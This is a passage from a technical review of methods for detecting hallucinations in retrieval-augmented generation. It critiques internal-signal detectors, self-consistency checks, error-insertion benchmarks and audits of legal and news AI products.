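In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average evidence score on faithful answers than on answers with errors. Sun and colleagues also scrambled the attention of 32 heads that tend to copy text and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Each change reduced the model's ability to predict faithful answers more than the same change to neighbouring parts did. These parts therefore matter for writing faithful answers, but this does not show that they cause the errors.

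On RAGTruth, a version that works on chunks of text had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B and 0.82 for Llama 2 13B, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best competing methods scored only slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.81. Sun and colleagues tuned the choice of heads, layers and weights separately for each model and dataset. For the 13B model, the best value of the weight β was 1.8 on RAGTruth but 0.2 on the other dataset. A developer would need labelled answers from their own system to choose these settings.

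### LUMINA

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids choosing attention heads and layers. It measures how much the model uses the evidence by running it over the same answer twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with random ones. If the model relied on the retrieved passages, its next-token predictions should change when random ones replace them.

Let P(u) and Q(u) be the probabilities of token u with the real and the random passages. The evidence score at each position is

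E = Σ over u, v of (P(u) − Q(u)) × (P(v) − Q(v)) × k(u, v)

where k(u, v) is the similarity of two tokens' vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Including k means that a switch from "bought" to "acquired" counts for less than a switch to an unrelated word.

Suppose the model has written "Harlow bought Brightwell for £" and makes these invented predictions for the next number:

| Next number | Real passages | Random passages |
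|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10, 20, 50 and 100, each | 0 | 0.2 |

If the vectors for different numbers are at right angles, the formula reduces to half the sum of the squared differences, which here is ½ × (0.8² + 0² + 4 × 0.2²) = 0.40. Identical predictions would give 0.

The score depends only on the model's predictions at that position, so it is 0.40 whether the model then samples the correct 40 or, by chance, the incorrect 14.

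To detect stored knowledge, LUMINA uses the logit lens to see how early the model settles on its most probable next token. If that token becomes probable only in the last layers, LUMINA takes this as a sign that the model was adding stored knowledge. It then multiplies the result by the ratio of the written token's probability to the most probable token's probability. For 14, this ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The adjustment therefore makes the wrong number look less suspicious than the right one would at the same position, although later words may change the overall score.

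The final score is half the stored-knowledge score minus half the evidence score, averaged over the answer. Yeh and colleagues checked whether the two scores behave as expected, for example whether the evidence score is higher with passages than without. Both scores passed, but other quantities could pass the same checks.

These are the AUROCs they report:

| Model | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, HalluRAG | LUMINA, HalluRAG |
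|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – |

HalluRAG consists of questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia sentences. LUMINA scores very high on it, but the published precision and recall figures suggest that each model's test set had only 10 to 20 bad answers. A much simpler score, based on the model's average uncertainty while writing, reached 0.91 for Llama 2 7B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B.

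The RAGTruth scores pool three tasks with very different error rates, so a detector can do well by recognizing the task. At the full dataset's error rates, flagging every business description and nothing else would flag 57% of Llama 2 13B's bad answers and only 4% of its good ones. That gives an AUROC of about 0.77, and the same method gives about 0.67 for Llama 2 7B. These figures are approximate because the test answers have somewhat fewer errors than the full dataset, but they mean that much less of the scores can be attributed to the internal signals. Yeh and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating each task separately.

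They also had GPT-5 sort 50 of the errors that LUMINA missed. It attributed 64% to the low scores that summaries tend to get. These answers contradicted the article somewhere but mostly followed it closely, and three wrong tokens hardly affect an average over 150. Among 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 24% to irrelevant or vague passages. A model that rightly declines to answer from such passages isn't using them much, so its refusal can look like a hallucination. Another 32% were labelling mistakes.

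### Retests of ReDeEP

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ran ReDeEP on RAGTruth and on TRIVIA+, their own dataset of naturally occurring errors in answers based on longer documents.

| Measure | Model inside ReDeEP | RAGTruth, its own answers | RAGTruth, all answers | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Llama 2 7B | 0.717 | 0.630 | 0.535 |
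| F1 | Llama 2 13B | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.531 |
| AUROC | Llama 2 7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.593 |
| AUROC | Llama 2 13B | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.600 |

About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ contain an error, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52. ReDeEP's F1 was barely higher.

ReDeEP scored poorly on TRIVIA+ partly because of the length of the texts. It stores the attention weights between every pair of tokens, so a text twice as long needs four times the memory. Even on a graphics card with 95 GB of memory, 14% of the answers were too long for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one. Chen and colleagues gave these answers a default score of 0.5. By a rough calculation, that alone would have lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.68 for the smaller model and from 0.73 to 0.64 for the larger one. The actual AUROCs were lower still, so ReDeEP probably also did worse on the answers it could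 process.

ReDeEP's drop from RAGTruth to TRIVIA+ is more likely to come from the mix of tasks than from which models wrote the answers. TRIVIA+ contains only questions. The models inside ReDeEP wrote none of the TRIVIA+ answers, but they hadn't written most of the RAGTruth answers either, so this can't explain much of the drop.

A second retest fits that explanation. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, scored RAGTruth's questions and summaries separately. ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.54 to 0.62 on questions and 0.47 to 0.52 on summaries, depending on the model. They were comparing ReDeEP with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers did. Even so, ReDeEP doesn't seem reliable enough to use on a new system without testing it there first.

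### Tracing relevance and measuring distance

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score the model gave a word it wrote and works backwards. It divides the score among the inputs to the last layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the evidence. The total stays the same throughout, and every token of the evidence ends up with a share of the score.

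Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LRP4RAG*, found that faithful answers tend to have slightly higher total relevance to the evidence. They tested this on Llama 2 7B's answers to RAGTruth questions, 52% of which contained errors. A simple threshold on relevance classified about 60% of the answers correctly, and a classifier trained on the pattern of relevance raised accuracy to 69.2%.

Their best version reached 73.4%, and 77.2% on Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and answers. It has a language model compare the sentences with the most relevance, the sentences that the model itself picks out as important, and the answer. Much of its accuracy may therefore come from comparing texts, as an ordinary judge does. It also took about 21 seconds per answer. GPT-4 produced the Dolly-15k labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer, so they measure correctness more than faithfulness.

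One weakness of this method is that it adds up relevance over every word, including words like "the" that carry little information about the source. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, keep only content words such as names, nouns, verbs and negations. They split the evidence and the answer into fragments and build a graph that links each answer fragment to the earlier fragments that contributed most to it. Answer fragments with errors tend to depend more on the model's own earlier words and less on the evidence. A small entailment-style model then checks whether each answer fragment agrees with its sources.

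In the main comparison, this method's highest F1 was 0.82 on RAGTruth and 0.90 on Dolly-15k. Linking each answer fragment to ten sources instead of the usual one or two raised the RAGTruth score to 0.86. All three scores treat faithful answers as the positive class, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores in earlier sections. About 60% of the answers in that part of RAGTruth are faithful, so a detector that labeled every answer faithful would score about 0.75. Tracing every token is also slow, which the paper lists as a limitation.

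Oblovatny and colleagues treat the vectors of the prompt, which includes the evidence, and those of the answer as two clouds of points and measure the distance between them. Answers with errors tend to lie farther from the prompt. The method uses up to six attention heads, chosen with labelled examples. Its best AUROC was 0.94 on SQuAD, a set of short questions about Wikipedia passages, but only 0.69 on RAGTruth questions and 0.60 on RAGTruth summaries. The researchers consider RAGTruth more representative of real use because its passages and answers are longer.

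### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no access to the inside of the model. It assumes that a model will repeat what it has a basis for and vary what it makes up. The version with an entailment model works as follows:

1. Give the model the same prompt N more times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. For each sentence s of the original answer, estimate the probability that each new answer contradicts it.
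3. Average these probabilities. A high average is a warning.

S(s) = (1/N) × Σ P(new answer n contradicts s)

In the invented example below, the model answers two questions about the Harlow passage and then repeats each answer four times.

| Original answer | Four repeats | Share that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Finch & Co. advised Harlow. | Finch & Co.; Marsh Partners; Oakley LLP; Reed & Sons | 3 of 4 |
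| Brightwell bought Harlow. | Brightwell bought Harlow, all four times | 0 of 4 |

The method catches the invented adviser but misses the reversed purchase. It compares the answers only with one another, so an error that appears in all of them looks like a well-supported fact.

Suppose a model misreads a passage 90% of the time. About 10% of the repeated answers will disagree with an original answer that contains the mistake, while about 90% will disagree with one that is right. SelfCheckGPT would therefore pass the wrong answer and flag the right one. More repeats don't help, because they only give a better estimate of how often the model makes the mistake.

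Retrieval systems are particularly at risk of repeating an error across answers, because the same model generates each answer from the same passages. The model may make the same mistake each time if a sentence is easy to misread, or if its training strongly favours a different date from the one in the evidence.

Yeh and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on RAGTruth with 20 extra answers per prompt. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.57 for four models, which is close to chance. SelfCheckGPT did better on TRIVIA+, where Chen and colleagues used it with stronger models.

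### Using the evidence and using it correctly

Internal signals can help show whether the evidence affected the answer, which the text alone does not reveal. LUMINA swaps real passages for random ones, which is close to the test that Tang and colleagues require before crediting retrieval with a correct answer. A developer could use this swap to find out whether a system is using its documents or mostly answering from memory.

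This is only indirect evidence of a grounding error. An answer is still faithful if the model takes a date from its training data and the passages also support that date. A model can also rely heavily on a passage and misstate its content.

Models often seem to misread evidence they have found. Sun and colleagues took answers with errors from Llama 2 7B and checked which part of the evidence the model had focused on while writing the faulty words. GPT-4o judged that part relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model loses information it has found more often than it fails to find it. *LRP4RAG* describes a similar case, in which the model answered a question about the oldest schools in California incorrectly even though the sentences with the most relevance named the right two schools.

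A reversed relation should be especially hard to detect this way. To write "Brightwell bought Harlow", a model can focus on the correct sentence and copy both names from it. Replacing the passage with random ones would probably change the model's predictions a lot. Both signals would suggest heavy use of the evidence, which these detectors treat as a sign of faithfulness. They should do better on an addition such as "to gain its patents", which draws little on the passage. These expectations are based on how the methods work, as none of these studies reports how often detectors that use internal signals detect each kind of error.

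The methods that look inside a model also need its weights, or at least its vectors and probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide these for every layer. One workaround is to have a second, open-weight model read the prompt and the answer, and to measure that model instead. Yeh and colleagues tried this on answers from several models, including GPT-4, and report that Qwen3-4B and Llama 4 Scout worked well as readers. LUMINA takes under a second for an answer of about 150 tokens on a high-end graphics card. But a score from a second model measures how much the passages help that model predict the answer, not whether GPT-4 used them, so the workaround gives up the main advantage of looking inside the model that wrote the answer.

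## Tests with inserted errors, and how far they carry over

Few studies report how often a detector catches each kind of error, partly because some kinds are rare. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, large models reversed a relation in 0.4% to 0.8% of their outputs. At that rate, someone would have to read roughly 7,000 to 15,000 answers to collect 58 natural reversals.

It is much quicker to take a good answer, insert one known error and see whether the detector flags the result. Doing this many times gives a detection rate for each kind of error k:

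D(k) = flagged answers with an inserted error of kind k / all answers with an inserted error of kind k

For example, a tester can take a correct answer about Harlow's purchase and swap the companies to see whether a detector catches reversed relations, or change the price to see whether it catches altered numbers. A careful tester also runs the original answer and a harmless paraphrase, because otherwise a detector that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

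### Errors inserted into answers about meetings

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used this design at Microsoft to test MARC, a judge they built for meeting assistants. The evidence is the whole transcript of a meeting, so there is no search step. MARC uses the transcript and the question to score the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure.

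The test had four steps:

1. Select 239 answers about 20 meetings, all of which MARC had scored at least 4 on both measures.
2. Have GPT-5.2 insert exactly one factual error into each answer and quote the passage of the transcript that contradicts it.
3. Use a program to confirm that the quoted passage appears in the transcript.
4. Have MARC score the edited answers.

The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts.

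| Inserted error | Answers | Detected | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or order | 12 | 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 97.9% | 93–99% |
| Claim reversal | 58 | 55 | 94.8% | 86–98% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83.3% | 61–94% |
| Number change | 56 | 44 | 78.6% | 66–87% |
| All | 239 | 219 | 91.6% | 87–95% |

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The table implies 12 missed number changes and 3 missed reversals, but in the text Khairy and colleagues give 14 and 1. If the text is right, MARC detected 75% of number changes and 98% of reversals. Either way, number changes are the hardest kind of error for MARC to detect. Khairy and colleagues suggest that a single altered digit is easy to overlook in an otherwise correct and well-structured answer.

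The 94.8% detection rate covers negated claims as well as reversed relations, because GPT-5.2 could "negate or invert" a claim. Turning an approval into a rejection, for example, counted as a reversal.

The overall rate of 91.6% probably overstates how well MARC detects errors, because GPT-5.2 both inserted the errors and powered MARC. A model can insert an error on purpose only if it recognizes the error as one. The program in step 3 doesn't remove this problem, because it checks only that a passage exists, not whether the passage contradicts the answer. The test also can't measure false alarms, since MARC had already passed all 239 original answers.

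All 20 missed answers scored exactly 4, which Khairy and colleagues take as a sign that MARC detected a problem. But original answers needed a score of only 4 to be included in the test, so some of these may have scored 4 before the errors were inserted.

MARC had a recall of 81% and a precision of 85% on a separate set of 90 answers labelled by Claude Sonnet 4. The set included deliberately shortened and incomplete answers as well as false ones, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 91.6%.

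### What the assistants got wrong on their own

Khairy and colleagues also searched for natural failures in three assistants: GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. One model chose the types of question most likely to cause failures, another wrote the questions, and MARC scored the assistant's answers. The results guided the next round of questions. On five transcripts, this search found failures in 7.1% of answers, against 2.9% when a program chose the question types at random.

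Belikova and Rykov use the term "semi-natural" for errors that a model makes by itself under conditions chosen to provoke them. Such errors resemble those in real use more than inserted errors do, but their frequency is no closer to the frequency of errors in real use.

The search produced 1,049 failures, which a language model sorted into categories:

| Natural failure | Share | Closest inserted error |
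|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase of vague words | 27.3% | None |
| Unjustified count or claim of completeness | 16.9% | Number change, in part |
| Wrong speaker | 16.0% | Wrong speaker |
| Tentative discussion reported as a decision | 13.4% | None |
| Invented or overspecified task | 10.4% | Invented detail |
| Wrong order of events | 8.6% | Wrong time or order |
| Others | 7.4% | Various |

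About 41% of the natural failures are of kinds that the insertion test didn't include. In an overconfident paraphrase, the assistant turns a meeting participant's vague words, such as "this" or "too great", into a definite claim. The insertion test started with correct, definite claims and made them false. Even the numerical errors differ. A typical natural one is "all three constraints" when the transcript mentions only two.

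This list has its own bias, because it contains only failures that MARC detected. If MARC misses a fifth of wrong numbers in natural answers too, their true share is higher than the list shows.

The mix of errors also depends on the model. Wrong-speaker errors made up 10.7% of failures for GPT-5.2-chat and 19.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, while invented or overspecified tasks made up 15.8% and 9.9%, respectively. A detection rate averaged over one model's errors may therefore not hold after a developer switches to another model.

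### Two inserting models and one set of dialogues

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, tested whether it matters which model inserts the errors. They started with 202 faithful Korean dialogues about financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each inserted one error per dialogue, and human annotators reviewed and corrected the results. The table shows how many of the errors two judges caught.

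| Kind of error | GPT-5 on GPT-4o's errors | GPT-5 on Gemini's errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPT-4o's errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro on Gemini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 84% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Baseless | 77% | 62% | 82% | 59% |
| Answers a different question | 82% | 41% | 93% | 68% |
| Answers without evidence | 90% | 74% | 95% | 74% |

The last row helps show how much the rates can differ by chance. To create those cases, Cho and colleagues kept the answer and replaced the passages that supported it, so neither model wrote an error. The rates still differ by 16 to 21 points, probably because each cell contains only about 20 cases. The similar gap for baseless claims could also be due to chance, but GPT-5's gap of 41 points for answers to a different question is too large for that.

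GPT-4o tended to drift off topic, which is easy to notice. Gemini instead took nearby information from the same document. In one example, the user asks when monitoring of preparations for a new fund-valuation rule will begin, and the answer gives the date the regulation takes effect.

Cho and colleagues count this as irrelevance, but when read with the question, it is also a merged claim, because it joins the monitoring to another event's date. None of these studies tests merged claims separately, so GPT-5's 41% may be the closest available figure. Zheng and colleagues' shuffled summaries are also similar to merged claims, since the individual claims remain correct but the story becomes false.

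These results don't suggest that judges find their own insertions easier to detect. GPT-4o caught 71% of the contradictions it had inserted itself and 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught 87% of its own contradictions and 90% of GPT-4o's. It also caught 69% of its own baseless claims and 87% of GPT-4o's. This weakens the objection to Microsoft's use of GPT-5.2 in both roles, although the models and texts were different.

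The errors that are hardest to detect also vary by field. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on four types of contradiction. The larger models missed fewer altered numbers and fewer changed qualifiers, such as "only" or "minimum", but were hardly better than the smaller ones at detecting swapped financial terms, such as "credit loan" for "mortgage loan".

If a developer has the share w(k) of each kind among a product's errors, the detection rates give an estimate of overall recall:

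R = Σ w(k) × D(k)

Contradictions make up 39% of the errors in K-FinHallu but only 20% of those that Cho and colleagues report from a deployed financial service. Baseless claims make up 19% of the errors in K-FinHallu and 37% in the service. Weighting GPT-5's recall on each kind of error by the service's mix gives an overall recall of about 76%, almost the same as the 77.5% it scored on the benchmark, so the mix matters little in this case. This estimate assumes that an inserted error is as hard to detect as a natural one of the same kind, which Cho and colleagues did not test.

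### TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used to retest ReDeEP, contains only natural errors. Its questions and passages come from five older datasets covering trivia, web searches, COVID-19 research and paragraphs that require some reasoning. A large commercial model from 2024, which Chen and colleagues can't name for legal reasons, answered the questions first. They kept the questions where its answer shared very little wording with the reference answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered those questions.

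The resulting set has 3,224 answers, and 35% of them contain a grounding error. Nobody edited the answers, but the choice of questions makes that rate a poor estimate of errors in normal use. The commercial model had errors in 18% of its answers, and the two smaller models in 41% and 43%. The evidence has a median length of 2,800 characters, about the maximum for RAGTruth's questions, and the longest text has 94,000.

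Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence, and two or four more labelled it if they disagreed. For the rest, Chen and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each answer. An answer counted as an error if at least one sentence was contradicted or baseless.

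Even these labels limit how well a detector can score. Three annotators who are each right 77% of the time and make independent mistakes would reach the right majority verdict about 87% of the time (0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23). If 13% of the final labels were wrong in each direction, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.8. The true limit may be higher because the weakest annotators had left, but some of what Chen and colleagues call room for improvement is probably label error.

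The same detectors were tested on HaluEval, RAGTruth's questions and TRIVIA+. HaluEval is a benchmark of inserted errors, made by asking ChatGPT to write wrong answers.

| Detector | F1, HaluEval | F1, RAGTruth | F1, TRIVIA+ | AUROC, HaluEval | AUROC, RAGTruth | AUROC, TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
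| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt with three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

Chen and colleagues point out that every detector has an F1 above 0.8 on the inserted errors and below 0.7 on the natural ones. For the plain judge, much of that gap comes from the difference in error rates. Half of the HaluEval answers are wrong, while the published precision and recall imply that fewer than a fifth of the RAGTruth test answers are. Measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, the judge did equally well on both, but the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT still did clearly better on the inserted errors.

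On TRIVIA+, the plain judge had a slightly higher F1 than the fine-tuned model. If anything, the comparison favours the fine-tuned model, because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold using the same answers they tested it on. The judge is also an old model, so a current one might do much better.

The plain judge caught 83% of the answers with a contradiction and 74% of those with only baseless claims. The reported percentages imply that only 27 answers in the test set were of the second kind, so the difference could be due to chance. Natural errors can be used to measure detection rates for broad categories, but even a dataset of this size has too few examples for finer ones.

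### Long evidence and noisy labels

All the detectors had lower scores when the evidence was long:

| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, 1,000 to 5,000 | F1, over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

F1 falls on long evidence partly because errors are less common in those answers (28%, against 40% for short evidence), which lowers precision. If the plain judge's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its F1 would fall by about 0.09, which matches the actual fall. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell by 0.22, so it probably is worse at detecting errors when the evidence is long, possibly because its training data left out the longest 16% of examples.

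Chen and colleagues also replaced the human labels with less reliable ones to see how scores would change. In one version, a language model labelled the test answers and agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The judge with three examples had an F1 of 0.692 against the human labels but 0.929 against the model's labels. These labels apparently came from the same model as the judge, so the two shared most of their mistakes. A developer who tests a judge on labels from a similar judge could therefore get a score that is far too high. Random label errors had the opposite effect and lowered the judge's F1 to 0.613.

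Noisy training labels did less damage, lowering the fine-tuned model's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of noise. Chen and colleagues' results show no clear difference between the effects of random mistakes and mistakes on hard cases, although their introduction describes the latter as more harmful.

### Two views of HaluEval

Sinha calls the errors in HaluEval real, while Chen and colleagues call them artificial. Sinha found similarity scores useless for detecting these errors, but the model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned detected almost all of them.

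The first disagreement is over whether to call HaluEval's errors "real". A language model wrote them, but because HaluEval's developers asked it for wrong answers, they are inserted errors. Belikova and Rykov also classify them as synthetic.

The results themselves are compatible because the two detectors use different information. Sinha's similarity score measures only how close an answer is to the evidence, while a fine-tuned model can use anything that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In the following invented example, each text is a vector of three numbers:

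- evidence: (1, 0, 0)
- good answers: (0.7, 0.7, 0)
- bad answers: (0.7, 0, 0.7)

The evidence has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both kinds of answer, so no similarity threshold can separate them. A classifier that uses the second number labels every answer correctly.

A model trained on HaluEval might learn to recognize ChatGPT's phrasing without checking any facts, because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, while the correct ones probably came with the original questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test this directly, but their plot of the answers' vectors shows separate groups for HaluEval and overlapping ones for RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

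In both studies, HaluEval was moderately hard for judges not trained on it. GPT-4o mini was right on 80% of Sinha's sample, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 81.5% of the sample used by Chen and colleagues.

Sinha's main finding about similarity doesn't depend on HaluEval, because the natural errors in RAGTruth gave nearly as bad a result. A second conclusion, that training models on human feedback makes their errors more plausible, is weaker. Sinha infers it by comparing HaluEval with biographies by the older GPT-3, whose errors were easier to detect. But GPT-3 made its errors naturally, while ChatGPT was asked for the wrong answers in HaluEval, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the request.

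Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset, so the fall in F1 from 0.996 to 0.663 also doesn't measure how well a detector trained on inserted errors works on natural ones. They leave training on one dataset and testing on another to future work.

### Blind spots, training and false alarms

Inserted errors are good for finding a detector's blind spots. If a detector accepts "Brightwell bought Harlow" in a one-sentence answer, it is unlikely to catch the same mistake in a long one. Inserted errors also let a developer check whether a new prompt or model has made the detector worse at catching some kind of error. A high detection rate on inserted errors is less informative, because natural errors may be subtler or of a kind that nobody thought to insert.

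Inserted errors are also useful for training, and there is direct evidence that the benefit carries over. Alfano and colleagues trained small judges on inserted errors and tested them on human-labeled summaries and retrieval-based answers. The average balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 65.1% to 77.4%, close to the 80.0% of a model ten times its size without this training. Gemma 2 9B rose from 75.6% to 78.5%.

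The method of inserting errors affected how much accuracy improved. The direct method has a model write a faithful summary and then put an error into each sentence. The indirect method has the model corrupt the source document and then summarize the corrupted version faithfully. For example, if the model changes the Harlow passage so that Brightwell is the buyer, an accurate summary of the new passage reverses the relation in the original. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the errors, the indirect method improved accuracy by 10.6 points on average and the direct method by 7.2.

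Alfano and colleagues explain that the small model struggled to insert errors directly. The indirect method may also leave fewer stylistic clues, since the good and bad examples are both ordinary summaries. When they replaced half of the inserted examples with human-labelled ones from another dataset, FRANK, the gain was slightly smaller (8.0 points instead of 10.0).

Lin and colleagues trained a detector only on errors inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. With about 250 false alarms, only about 7% of its flags were right, a figure that can't be predicted from inserted errors.

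## Errors observed in products in public use

Like customers, people who audit a commercial product usually see only the answer and its links. They can't compare the answer with the passages the model received, because the product doesn't show them. Instead they compare each statement with its cited source, the facts, or both. Unlike the meeting-assistant study, which tested models on archived transcripts, these audits find errors that reach users, including links to real documents that don't support the sentences citing them.

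A citation can be wrong even when the claim is faithful to the retrieved text. For example, a model may take the price of Brightwell from one passage while the RAG product links to another. A user who follows the link will find no support for the price, just as they would if the model had made a grounding error.

### Legal research tools in spring 2024

Legal publishers promoted retrieval as a way to prevent hallucination. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

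The researchers published a plan with 202 queries before running them, so that they couldn't choose queries based on the results. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts. They ran the queries on Westlaw from 23 to 27 May 2024 and on the other two tools between 22 March and 22 April.

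Magesh and colleagues scored every response by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They also scored the citations in correct responses. For example, a tool might correctly say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. That answer is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. It is "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing. The researchers counted incorrect and misgrounded responses as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded responses as incomplete.

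| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

GPT-4 without any search hallucinated more often than Lexis+ AI, Westlaw or Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect its longer answers, which leave more room for error. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate makes it look more reliable than it was, because it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers and often couldn't provide an answer. Among complete responses, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 47% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

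Magesh and colleagues compared answers with the law as it stood, so an answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case counts as a hallucination, and their rates are not rates of grounding errors. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real, still valid case that describes the old standard, so the answer was probably faithful to that case, though wrong about the law. The queries were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't show how often a lawyer would see an error in ordinary work.

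### Real cases cited for things they don't support

In one answer, Westlaw's tool cited *Bragg v. Linden Research* as a case in which the court recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game Second Life. The case is real and the passage mentions those rights, but the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the company being sued. Checking that the case exists would not catch this error, nor would checking for matching words.

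The table translates this and four other published examples into the kinds of error defined earlier.

| Answer | Cited source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The court in *Bragg* recognized players' rights | The defendant announced that it would recognize them | Wrong attribution |
| *Doo v. Packwood* found a restriction on a grocery store potentially unenforceable | The trial court found this, and the *Doo* court reversed it | Wrong attribution |
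| A dying person's statement could be admissible in any case that meets the conditions | The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases | Lost condition |
| The government can be sued over certain wrongs by its officers only if they were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests | The officers need not have been doing any of these | Contradicted, no exact match |
| In *Robers v. U.S.*, a lender that receives collateral has got back part of the loan money | The Supreme Court held the opposite | Contradicted, no exact match |

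The last two examples don't fit the earlier list because one adds a condition instead of dropping one, and the other states the opposite of a ruling without swapping anyone's role. Magesh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the examples don't show which kinds of error are most common.

LexisNexis (2024) replied in June 2024 that it does deliver "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and noted that its tool had outperformed competitors in several areas. The promise seems to mean that the links lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet that standard. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it after they released their first results.

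All three products have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterward, and beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about applying the 2024 results to current products. It also describes a decision of 3 April 2026 in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that lawyers still have to check the output.

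### News assistants in May and June 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers generated between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They counted a problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or otherwise seriously affect the answer.

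| Assistant, May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Direct quotes, where the answer had any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
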